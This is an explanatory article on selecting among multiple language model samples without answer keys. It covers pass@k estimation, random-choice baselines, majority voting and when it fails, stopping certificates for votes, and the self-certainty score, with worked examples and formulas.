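# Choosing one answer among several language model samples without labels: self-certainty, majority voting, and coding and agent tasks

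## The task: many samples, one answer, no answer key

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, usually picking each piece partly by chance, so the same question can get a correct answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Developers take advantage of this by running the model several times on one task and returning a single output to the user. Each complete output is called a sample, or candidate, and N is the number of candidates for one task.

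Producing the candidates takes only computing time, but choosing among them is harder because there is no answer key when the choice is made. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each. When they drew 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. But a programmer using autocomplete wants one completion, and usually has no tests to run on a hundred of them. Choosing the sample to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5% of the problems, far below the 77.5% that a perfect choice would have solved.

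### Where the differences between samples come from

A model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed, typically at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

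$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the task and the tokens before it.

T is the temperature, which the developer sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between the rows below.

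| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

As T approaches zero, the top token takes nearly all the probability. When T is set to exactly zero, most software takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. N greedy runs give N near-identical outputs, so a selector has almost nothing to choose between. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the outputs can still differ a little because servers process requests in batches. A different batch can slightly change the computed logits, which is enough to flip the choice when two tokens are almost tied.

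A higher temperature makes the samples more varied but somewhat lowers their average quality. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best when they drew a single sample, and 0.8 was best when they drew 100 and needed only one to be correct.

Because every token becomes part of the input for the next step, one different draw near the start can change everything after it. The full record of a sample is its trajectory, and what a trajectory contains depends on the task:

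- For a maths problem it is a stretch of reasoning followed by a short final answer. On AIME, a school mathematics competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, the answer is always an integer.
- For a programming problem it is usually some reasoning and then code. Two programs can differ in nearly every line and compute the same function, so researchers score the code by running tests on it.
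- For an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, the trajectory is a loop. The model writes an output, the surrounding software reads it as an action such as a search or a file edit, the environment returns an observation, and the observation joins the text that the model reads next.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for instance, describes a coding benchmark in which the agent receives a code repository and a bug report. The agent investigates, edits the files, and stops. Unit tests then run on the modified code. Small differences matter more in such a multi-step task than in plain text. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but they return different customers, and every later step builds on that result.

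### Choosing without labels

A task $x$ has $N$ candidate answers, $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Each candidate $y_i$ has a correctness value $c_i$, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A selector is a rule that takes $x$ and the $N$ candidates and returns the index $s$ of one candidate. It may use the text of the candidates, the probabilities that the model computed while writing them, or further calls to a model. It has no access to the values $c_i$.

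The rule also has to return one of the candidates unchanged. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, separates selection from repair, in which a model rewrites an answer and may produce one that was never in the pool. Unlike selection, repair can succeed on a task where all N candidates are wrong.

Labels are outside knowledge of correctness, such as an answer key or a hidden test suite. Researchers use them only after the selector has chosen, to measure how often it chose well. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified to score the selected patches but did not give the selector access to the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the agent that writes the patch is given the text of the issue but cannot see the tests either.

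The division is easy to break by accident. SWE-rebench, a public leaderboard for coding agents, warns of teams that report pass@N as pass@1 or let information from the final tests leak into their results.

Public tests, the example tests that come with a problem, are a borderline case. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, Hu drew five candidates per problem. The first candidate was correct 72.33% of the time. Selecting with the public tests raised this to 80.47%, while selecting with model-generated tests raised it only to 75.03%. Using public tests is legitimate when the user supplies them, but a developer whose users provide only a plain-language request is unlikely to get the larger gain.

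### The floor and the ceiling

Selector accuracy is the share of tasks on which the returned candidate is correct. It is hard to interpret without pass@1, the average accuracy of a single sample, and pass@N, the share of tasks for which at least one of N samples is correct.

Both are simple to estimate once labels are available. As *N-GRPO* (2026) notes, the mean accuracy over all the samples is an unbiased estimate of pass@1, and when the pool holds exactly N samples, pass@N only asks whether any of them is correct. For a smaller number k out of n samples, c of them correct, Chen and colleagues use

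$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the tasks. The fraction is the chance that k samples, drawn from the n without replacement, are all wrong. The tempting shortcut, $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ with $\hat p$ the measured pass@1 on a task, is biased and comes out too low on average.

Pass@N is the ceiling for any selector, since a rule that returns one of N candidates cannot succeed when all N are wrong. This ceiling need not approach 100%, however many samples one draws. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) increased the number of samples per question on AIME 2025 from 1,024 to 13,312 for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model appeared to solve a few more questions, but when they had GPT-5 check the reasoning, the new successes turned out to be guesses that were right only because so many integers had been sampled.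 On short-answer tasks, pass@N at very large N can therefore include correct answers that nothing in the trajectory supports.

The floor is random choice, which returns a candidate drawn uniformly from the pool. Its expected accuracy equals pass@1 whatever N is. Let $p$ be the chance that one sample for the task is correct, and let the index $J$ be uniform on 1 to N and independent of the candidates. Then

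$$\mathbb{E}[c_J] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[c_i]$$

$$= \frac{1}{N}\cdot N p = p.$$

If each candidate for a task has the same chance $p$ of being correct, a random pick also has chance $p$, even when the candidates are not independent. Averaging $p$ over tasks gives pass@1. Consistent with this, in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), the accuracy of a random pick from one, two or three runs changed by less than one percentage point in each of six reported comparisons, for example from 0.895 to 0.887 to 0.886.

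Drawing more samples therefore does not improve accuracy by itself. A developer who pays for 64 samples and picks one at random gets the accuracy of a single sample at 64 times the price. A selector has to beat single-sample accuracy to justify that extra cost.

Greedy decoding is a different baseline from pass@1, and papers often report both. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), QwQ-32B scored 56.7% on AIME 2025 with greedy decoding, against a pass@1 of 68.5%. The smaller Ministral-3-14B scored 33.0% on an agent benchmark with greedy decoding, against a pass@1 of 26.5%. A selector that beats greedy decoding in the first case may still be worse than picking a sample at random. Some pools also mix samples from different temperatures, such as the six from 0 to 1 used in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues,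 2026). The right baseline is then the average accuracy of the mixed pool, which need not match pass@1 at any one temperature.

### How much of the available gain a selector recovers

With a floor and a ceiling in hand, one number describes a selector on a given pool:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{selector} - \text{random}}{\text{pass@}N - \text{random}}$$

Sunkaraneni and colleagues call this quantity oracle-gap recovery. Zero means the selector did no better than chance, one means it found a correct candidate wherever there was one, and a negative value means it did worse than chance. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) instead reports the remaining gap, which is pass@N minus the selector's accuracy, in percentage points.

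An invented example shows how it behaves. A model attempts five tasks, eight times each, and two selectors choose from the same pools.

| Task | Correct samples of 8 | Random choice | Ceiling | Selector X | Selector Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100% | 100% | right | right |
| B | 6 | 75% | 100% | right | wrong |
| C | 4 | 50% | 100% | right | wrong |
| D | 1 | 12.5% | 100% | wrong | right |
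| E | 0 | 0% | 0% | wrong | wrong |
| Average | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Selector X recovers (60 − 47.5) / (80 − 47.5), or about 38% of the available gain. Selector Y found the one correct sample on task D but recovers −23%, because it chose incorrect samples on tasks B and C, where at least half of the candidates were correct.

The selector makes no difference on tasks A and E. Removing both would change every average in the table but not the share recovered, which is why that share is a better guide than raw accuracy when two benchmarks differ in difficulty. Task D accounts for 17.5 of the 32.5 points between random choice and the ceiling. A rule that follows the majority of candidates will tend to do well on B and C but miss most of D's points.

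In practice, almost all tasks can be like A and E. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, Hu found that all five candidates gave the same answer in 87.54% of pools. Only 3.03% of the questions had a wrong first candidate and a correct one elsewhere in the pool, so a perfect selector would have raised accuracy by only about three percentage points over always taking the first candidate. Measuring this share first takes little work and can show that a selector isn't worth building.

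A selector can also score well because many of the candidates in the pool are already correct. In *GRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions about data tables, the average pool held 3.66 valid candidates, of which 2.32 were correct. A random pick was right in 62.9% of decisions, so a selector that scored 65% would have added only about two points. Mächtle and colleagues studied models that turn compiled machine code back into readable source code. On one benchmark, their best selector that did not run the candidates reached 73.3%, compared with 68.2% for random choice and a ceiling of 92.7%. It therefore recovered about a fifth of the gap between random choice and the ceiling. The same calculation gives 17% for the 2021 Codex-S figures.

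Much higher values are possible. With eight trajectories per task from the model GPT-5.4 nano, Sunkaraneni and colleagues reached 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified against a ceiling of 79.0%. Using 67.0% as the floor, they calculated that they had recovered 78.3% of the gap between floor and ceiling. That floor came from one separate run, and the average of the eight trajectories may differ from it. If the true floor were 69%, the share recovered would be 74%; if it were 65%, the share would be 81%. The choice of floor does not affect their finding that 89% of the tasks the system still failed had no correct patch in the pool, so better selection could have solved only the other 11%.

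Negative values also occur in real experiments. On the agent benchmark τ²-Bench, Zhao and colleagues found that several selectors built on the model's own token probabilities scored below pass@1. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) found that pass@N rose by roughly half when they went from one trajectory to four. The accuracy of every selection method they tried lagged behind pass@N and sometimes fell.

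### Four ways to choose

Selectors that work without labels fall into four families, which differ in what they need. Random choice needs only the candidates. Counting, usually called majority voting, returns the most frequent final answer and needs answers that a program can check for equivalence. Confidence methods rank the candidates by a score such as self-certainty and need the token probabilities that the model computed while generating them. Judging uses a language model to score or compare the candidates and needs extra model calls for every task.

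## Counting matching answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting under the name self-consistency. The winning answer needs more votes than any other answer, but it doesn't need more than half of the votes.

Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question from Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The majority vote was right on 74.4% of the questions. Greedy decoding, which produces one answer by taking the most probable token at each step, was right on 56.5%. Weighting each vote by the model's average per-token probability for that sample made almost no difference, at 74.1%.

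They explained this with the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. Whether voting helps on a given question depends on whether the hypothesis holds for that question.

### The procedure

1. Draw N samples independently, at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is".
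3. Normalise the answers, so that different ways of writing the same thing become identical.
4. Count the votes for each distinct answer.
5. If two or more answers tie for first place, apply a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance.
6. Return one of the samples that gave the winning answer.

With $a_i$ for the normalised answer of sample $i$, steps 4 and 5 compute

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

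where the indicator is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Normalising answers before counting them can change the winner. Suppose seven samples answer a probability question with 1/2, 0.5, 0.5, 50%, 3/4, 3/4 and 3/4. If the program compares the raw text, 3/4 wins with three votes. If it converts the answers to numbers first, one half wins with four. Most code and agent output cannot be normalised this way.

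The eighth sample should not count as a vote. If the program treated "no answer" as an answer, "no answer" could win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drops such samples before counting. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps them in the total, which lowers the winner's share. The winner is the same either way, but in the example its share is four sevenths under the first rule and one half under the second. The difference matters if a developer accepts the winner only when its share is above some threshold.

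Truncation can also remove most of the votes. In the training runs of *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 45–68% of attempts before they reached an answer, while a limit of 4,096 cut off 4–15% on the same family of models. Only short attempts finish within a tight limit, and they may not be representative, so raising the limit is safer than voting among the attempts that finished.

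Ties are frequent when N is small. With two samples, every disagreement is a tie, and breaking it at random gives an accuracy of $p^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2p(1-p) = p$, where $p$ is the chance that one sample is correct, so two votes are no better than one. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives the general result for yes/no decisions, which is that an even number of votes with fair tie-breaking has the same accuracy as the odd number just below it.

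Any tie-breaking rule is acceptable if it doesn't depend on the correct answer. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* picks the answer that appeared first. Bahuguna uses alphabetical order, which favours option A on multiple-choice questions, but switching to random tie-breaking changed his results only in the third decimal place. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) scores ties as wrong, which is usable in an experiment but not in a deployed selector, which has to return an answer.

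### Why the correct answer does not need half the votes

Let $p_a$ be the probability that one sample ends in answer $a$. As the number of samples N grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches $p_a$, so the winner becomes the model's most probable answer, called the mode of the distribution. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) treats this result as a many-answer version of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The result requires independent samples and a single most probable answer.

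The correct answer thus has to be the most common one, but its share of the samples can be far below 50%. This is a stricter requirement than that of pass@N, which rises with N whenever the correct answer has any chance of appearing. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that making the samples more varied can raise pass@N without making the vote more accurate, and can make the vote less accurate if the correct answer is no longer the most common.

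A model might answer a question correctly 30% of the time and give each of fourteen wrong answers 5% of the time. A randomly chosen sample would then be wrong 70% of the time. But the correct answer is six times as common as any other, and one of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's bounds guarantees that 51 samples are enough for the most common answer to be correct at least 95% of the time.

Now suppose the correct answer has 40% and one wrong answer has 35%, with the remaining 25% scattered. The model is more accurate than before, but the vote needs many more samples. Each new sample changes the correct answer's lead over its rival by +1 with probability $p_1 = 0.40$, by −1 with probability $p_2 = 0.35$, and otherwise by nothing. The change has mean $p_1 - p_2 = 0.05$ and variance

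$$\sigma^2 = p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2 = 0.7475.$$

After N samples the lead has mean $0.05N$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt N$. Treating it as normally distributed, the lead is positive with 95% probability once its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

$$N \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.7475}{0.05^2} \approx 809.$$

So it takes about 800 samples by this approximation. The bound used in the first example, which holds exactly, gives about 1,800. Even with only 64 samples, the approximation predicts that voting returns the correct answer about 68% of the time, compared with 40% for a random pick.

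The gap between the top two answers matters far more than the accuracy of a single sample, because the required N grows with the inverse square of the gap. With a gap of ten points instead of five, about 200 samples would be enough. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) uses the same relationship to explain why voting levels off quickly while pass@N keeps rising.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, show this levelling off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@1 of 47.1%. Majority voting over ten samples raised accuracy to 61.6%, and both fifty and a hundred samples gave 62.2%. Ten samples are enough when the correct answer has a wide lead. On most of the remaining questions, the top answers are nearly tied or a wrong answer is the most common.

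### When the commonest answer is wrong

If the two probabilities in the last example are swapped, the correct answer has 35% and the wrong one 40%. A random choice is then right 35% of the time, while a vote among 800 samples is right about 5% of the time, and more samples make the vote less accurate. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) proves more generally that if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one by $\gamma$, the chance that N votes return the correct answer is at most $e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$.

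With nine samples per problem on MATH-500, Li and Long found that a wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Only 6.6% of problems had a correct sample that lost the vote. On most of the other problems where a wrong answer won, no sample was correct, so voting could not have chosen the correct answer.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, recorded the decline vote by vote. They asked language models whether the record of a coding agent's work satisfied one specific requirement, and compared the yes-or-no replies with human labels. They asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B nine times per decision, then separated out the 19.8% of decisions on which fewer than half of its replies were right.

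| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on decisions with single-call accuracy below 0.5 | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Change in overall score, in points | – | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |

The zero in the first row follows from the group's definition. The group includes only decisions for which at most four of the nine replies were right, so the majority vote of those nine must be wrong. The second row avoids this problem because it covers all the decisions. Its overall score rose slightly and then fell below its starting point. GPT-OSS-120B was the exception among the six judges tested this way. The other five scored higher with nine votes than with one, and made most of their gains within three to five votes.

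An overall score can rise and then fall even though accuracy on each decision only rises or only falls. In an invented example, 60% of yes/no decisions are easy, with single-call accuracy of 0.85, and 40% are hard, with single-call accuracy of 0.45.

| Votes | Easy decisions | Hard decisions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 45% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 43% | 73% |
| 9 | 99% | 38% | 75% |
| 25 | 100% | 31% | 72% |
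| 101 | 100% | 16% | 66% |

As the vote includes more calls, accuracy on the easy decisions rises quickly and levels off near 100%, while accuracy on the hard ones falls slowly toward zero. In the limit, the vote gets every easy decision right and every hard one wrong, so its overall accuracy is 60%, nine points below that of a single call.

Liu's formula for the effect of two more votes shows where the difference in speed comes from. For a decision with single-call accuracy $q$, going from $2n+1$ to $2n+3$ votes changes the accuracy by

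$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{n+1}\,(2q-1).$$

The last factor gives the change its sign, which is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The power of $q(1-q)$ determines how long the change continues as votes are added. It shrinks fastest for decisions with $q$ far from one half, so later votes mostly affect those with $q$ near one half. If these close decisions lean towards the wrong answer, the total eventually falls.

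*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) had already worked out the case of two difficulty levels, including the reverse pattern, in which accuracy dips and then recovers. A developer cannot predict the pattern from single-call accuracy. Liu constructs five sets of decisions that all start at 75% accuracy. With more calls, accuracy stays flat in one set, falls in another, rises slowly in a third, rises and then falls in a fourth, and dips and then recovers in the fifth.

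A small labelled set can help estimate the benefit of voting. According to *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), recording whether each of two calls per item is correct is enough to calculate an upper limit on the accuracy gained from additional votes on yes/no decisions. If the two calls are nearly always both right or both wrong, voting can improve accuracy only a little.

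### Votes are weakest on the questions that need them

*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (November 2026) tested majority voting on 29,434 maths problems. Its method trains a model without labels, and the obvious way to do that is to treat the most common answer as correct. The researchers sampled Qwen3-4B eight times per problem, with its long private reasoning switched off, and checked the most common answer against the answer key.

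The model was uncertain on 9,218 of the problems, meaning that at most six of the eight attempts agreed. On 28% of these, no answer appeared in half or more of the attempts. On the other 72%, the most common answer was correct 69% of the time. Over the whole set, 9% of problems had no answer that appeared in half or more of the attempts, and the most common answer was correct on 87% of the rest. These figures imply that the most common answer was correct on roughly 93% of the problems where seven or eight attempts agreed, but almost any single attempt on those problems would have given the same answer.

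A vote can still return a winner on the 28%, since it needs only a plurality. The researchers set those problems aside because wrong labels can harm training. A developer who must answer every question would return the winner, though it would probably be less reliable.

The paper also includes a simple model of why agreement breaks down. Suppose a problem takes $k$ independent steps, the language model gets each one right with probability at most $\bar p$, and a different result at any step leads to a different final answer. Two attempts then agree with probability at most $\bar p^k$. If $\bar p$ is 90%, this bound is 35% for ten steps and 12% for twenty. As noted in the paper, the calculation leaves out shared mistakes, but these do occur in real samples. In one of the paper's examples, six of eight attempts made the same mistake and outvoted the correct answer, 296.

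Voting does harm more often on harder questions and with weaker models. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each question in GPQA-Diamond and compared a majority vote over all 64 with a single sample. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

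Strong agreement also did not identify the questions where the winning answer could be trusted. In the group where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama it was correct 28.6% of the time, less often than in the group where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepts the winner of eight samples if it has at least three quarters of the votes, and otherwise draws the full 64. The rule used about a third fewer samples than always drawing 64, but was no more accurate. Both models are small and several generations old, so the percentages will not carry over to current systems, but the same mechanism will apply to any question where a model's most common answer is wrong.

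### What a vote certificate guarantees

The sample-size formula depends on the gap between the top two answers, which a developer doesn't know in advance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan avoid this problem with a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, which checks after every sample whether the leading answer is really ahead.

The rule works like a series of bets with a stake that starts at 1. In a simple version, each new vote for the leader multiplies the stake by 1.5, each new vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.5, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. If the leader is actually no more probable than the runner-up, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 20, which eight votes in a row for the leader would cross, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. Because the bound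 covers every point in the sampling, the developer can check the stake after each sample without weakening the guarantee.

The procedure places a second stake on the leader against all the answers outside the top two, taken together. Sampling stops when both stakes have reached the threshold. If the budget runs out first, the procedure returns the leader with the note "abstained".

The second bet makes the basic rule stricter than the vote. In the earlier example with fourteen wrong answers at 5% each, the answers outside the top two add up to 65%, more than twice the leader's 30%. The rule would issue no certificate at least 95% of the time, even though a vote over 51 samples almost always picks the right answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan describe an extension that reduces this problem by testing the leader against several runners-up separately.

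The test in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) compares the target answer with its closest observed rival, rather than with all its rivals added together, and puts an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared. The developer has to choose the target before drawing the samples for the test, for instance by using an earlier batch. *CITE* also proves that every valid test needs more samples in the worst case as the target's lead shrinks. For a target with probability $p$ and lead $\delta$, that number grows at least in proportion to $p/\delta^2 + 1/p$.

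The reductions in sampling so far are modest. On MATH-500, with a budget of 100 samples per problem and an error rate of 10%, the Martingale Majority Certificate used an average of 74.9 samples for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and matched the full vote's 62.2% accuracy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it used an average of 86.5 samples.

That 62.2% also shows the limit of the guarantee. A certificate with a 10% error rate means there is at most a 10% chance that the vote stopped on something other than the model's most probable answer, not that the answer is right 90% of the time. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write that enough samples make the vote "correct", by which they mean that it matches this most probable answer. Ota and colleagues call their guarantee "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". If a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, more sampling will eventually produce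 a certificate for the wrong answer.

Both certificates also assume independent samples. Some systems save computation by generating the start of the reasoning once and sampling several continuations from it. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that such samples are correlated. An answer that clearly leads among the continuations of one opening may not be the model's most probable answer across all possible openings.

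Bounding the rate of wrong answers requires labels. Li and Long tested several vote sizes for GPT-4.1 mini on 659 labelled GSM8K problems and selected five votes, which gave an error rate of 3.9%. After accounting for having chosen among several vote sizes, they could certify with 95% confidence that the true error rate was below 10.9%. This bound applies to the average over similar problems, so it does not show whether a particular answer is right.

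## Scoring each sample by self-certainty

A majority vote uses only each sample's final answer. A confidence method instead reduces each sample's next-token probabilities to one number. It doesn't need matching samples, so it can also choose among programs or essays.

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) proposed a score called self-certainty. It measures how far the model's next-token distributions are, on average, from a distribution in which every token is equally likely.

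### The formula

Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $n$ the number of tokens in sample $y$. Let $p(j \mid x, y_{<i})$ be the probability that the model gives to vocabulary entry $j$ at position $i$, after reading the task $x$ and the sample's earlier tokens. Then

$$\text{self-certainty}(y) = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\cdot p(j\mid x,y_{<i})\big).$$

The formula comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $q$ and $p$ it equals $\sum_j q_j \log(q_j/p_j)$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Kang and colleagues use the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token probability $1/V$, as $q$ and the model's distribution at position $i$ as $p$:

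$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = \sum_{j=1}^{V}\frac1V\log\frac{1/V}{p_j} = -\frac1V\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log(V p_j).$$

The score is the average of this over the $n$ positions. A flat distribution scores zero. The score grows without limit as the probability of any single token approaches zero.

Substituting the softmax function, at temperature 1, gives a form that is easier to compute. For logits $z_j$, the score at one position is

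$$\log\sum_{j} e^{z_j} \;-\; \frac1V\sum_{j} z_j \;-\; \log V.$$

When one token has nearly all the probability, the first term is almost equal to that token's logit. The score is then roughly the top logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary, minus $\log V$. Since $\log V$ is the same for every sample from one model, leaving it out does not change the ranking.

### From logits to a chosen candidate

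1. Draw N samples for the task.
2. At each position of each sample, take the logits for the whole vocabulary, before any filtering.
3. Compute the position's score with the expression above.
4. Average the scores over all positions in the sample.
5. If the task requires a final answer, set aside the samples that have none.
6. Return the remaining sample with the highest average.

The model computes the logits anyway, so the score adds almost no computation. Storing all the logits, however, would take about half a megabyte per position with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes per number, or about 330 gigabytes for 64 samples of 10,000 tokens each. The software should therefore reduce each position's logits to one number during generation. Another option is to score the samples afterwards, as Kim and Kim (2026) did in *Reasoning or Fluency?* by running each finished sample back through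 a model in a single pass.

Step 2 specifies "before any filtering" because many systems sample with a filter such as top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold a set share of the probability. The filter gives all other tokens a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The implementation in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.self_certainty* removes these infinite entries and averages the rest. This is harmless if the code receives the unfiltered distribution. But if a filter has left only one token, with probability 1, the code gives that position a score of zero, the lowest possible, even though the model was surest there.

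LM-Polygraph also returns the score with its sign reversed, so choosing the sample with the highest value would select the least certain one.

### How self-certainty differs from perplexity and entropy

An older confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the sample:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Chen and colleagues used the average log-probability of each sample's tokens to choose among Codex samples in 2021. Perplexity is the exponential of this average with its sign reversed, so choosing the lowest perplexity always selects the same sample as choosing the highest average log-probability. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave probability 1 to every token it wrote.

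Entropy uses the whole distribution at each position:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j\log p_j.$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and $\log V$ when the distribution is flat, so a selector picks the sample with the lowest average entropy. Like self-certainty, entropy is related to a KL divergence between $p$ and the uniform distribution $U$, but with the arguments in the opposite order, since $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \log V - H$. As a result, entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, and improbable tokens hardly count. In self-certainty every token has the same weight, $1/V$, so the improbable tokens dominate because there are many of them and their log-probabilities are large in magnitude.

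A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the effect. For the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty is

$$-\tfrac14\,[\log 3.88 + 3\log 0.04] = -\tfrac14\,[1.356 - 9.657] \approx 2.08.$$

The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 2.08 |
| 0.97, 0.028, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.143 | 2.97 |
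| 0.60, 0.399998, 0.000001, 0.000001 | 0.673 | 5.88 |

The top token has the same probability in the first two rows. Entropy differs between them by about 14%, but self-certainty is 43% higher in the second row because the last two tokens are ten times less probable. The third row is close to an even split between two tokens, and it has both the highest entropy and by far the highest self-certainty. A high score therefore means that the model gives almost no probability to most of its vocabulary, which can be true even when it is undecided between two continuations.

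In a real vocabulary the improbable tokens matter even more, and most of the score comes from tokens that the model would almost never write. Kang and colleagues give examples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with scores between about 16 and 18. Even if those scores leave out the constant $\log V$, a score of 17 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is $e^{-17}$, or about four in a hundred million.

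Self-certainty at a position also doesn't depend on which token the software draws there. In the second row, drawing the token with probability 0.028 gives a log-probability of −3.58 instead of −0.03, but self-certainty is still 2.97. An improbable draw affects the score only by changing the model's predictions at later positions.

Kang and colleagues give a partial theoretical reason for their choice of score. They prove that if a target token's probability is greater than $\sum_j p_j^2$, a small training step that makes the token more probable also raises self-certainty at that position. The most probable token always meets this condition unless its probability is already 1. Training therefore tends to raise self-certainty where the model has learned what comes next. Only experiments can show whether correct samples score higher than incorrect ones for the same question.

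They also tested replacing the uniform reference distribution with token frequencies from the model's own answers to maths problems. With 64 samples, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 56.8% with the new reference and 56.5% with the uniform one. On GSM8K it fell from 88.6% to 86.4%. Each figure comes from a single trial, but the MATH result suggests that the reference doesn't need to be uniform on that dataset.

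### Versions that use only the top probabilities

Software often returns only the few most probable tokens at each position, so later papers average over those alone. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, and *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) both use the top 20 and apply the name self-certainty to

$$-\frac1{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{i,(j)},$$

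where $p_{i,(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest probability at position $i$ and $k$ is 20. *SCATR* (2026) uses the top 10 for a score that it calls token confidence. Scorio, a software library for combining samples, first rescales the top probabilities so that they add up to one. Its documentation describes the result as a "biased but empirically monotone proxy" for the full score.

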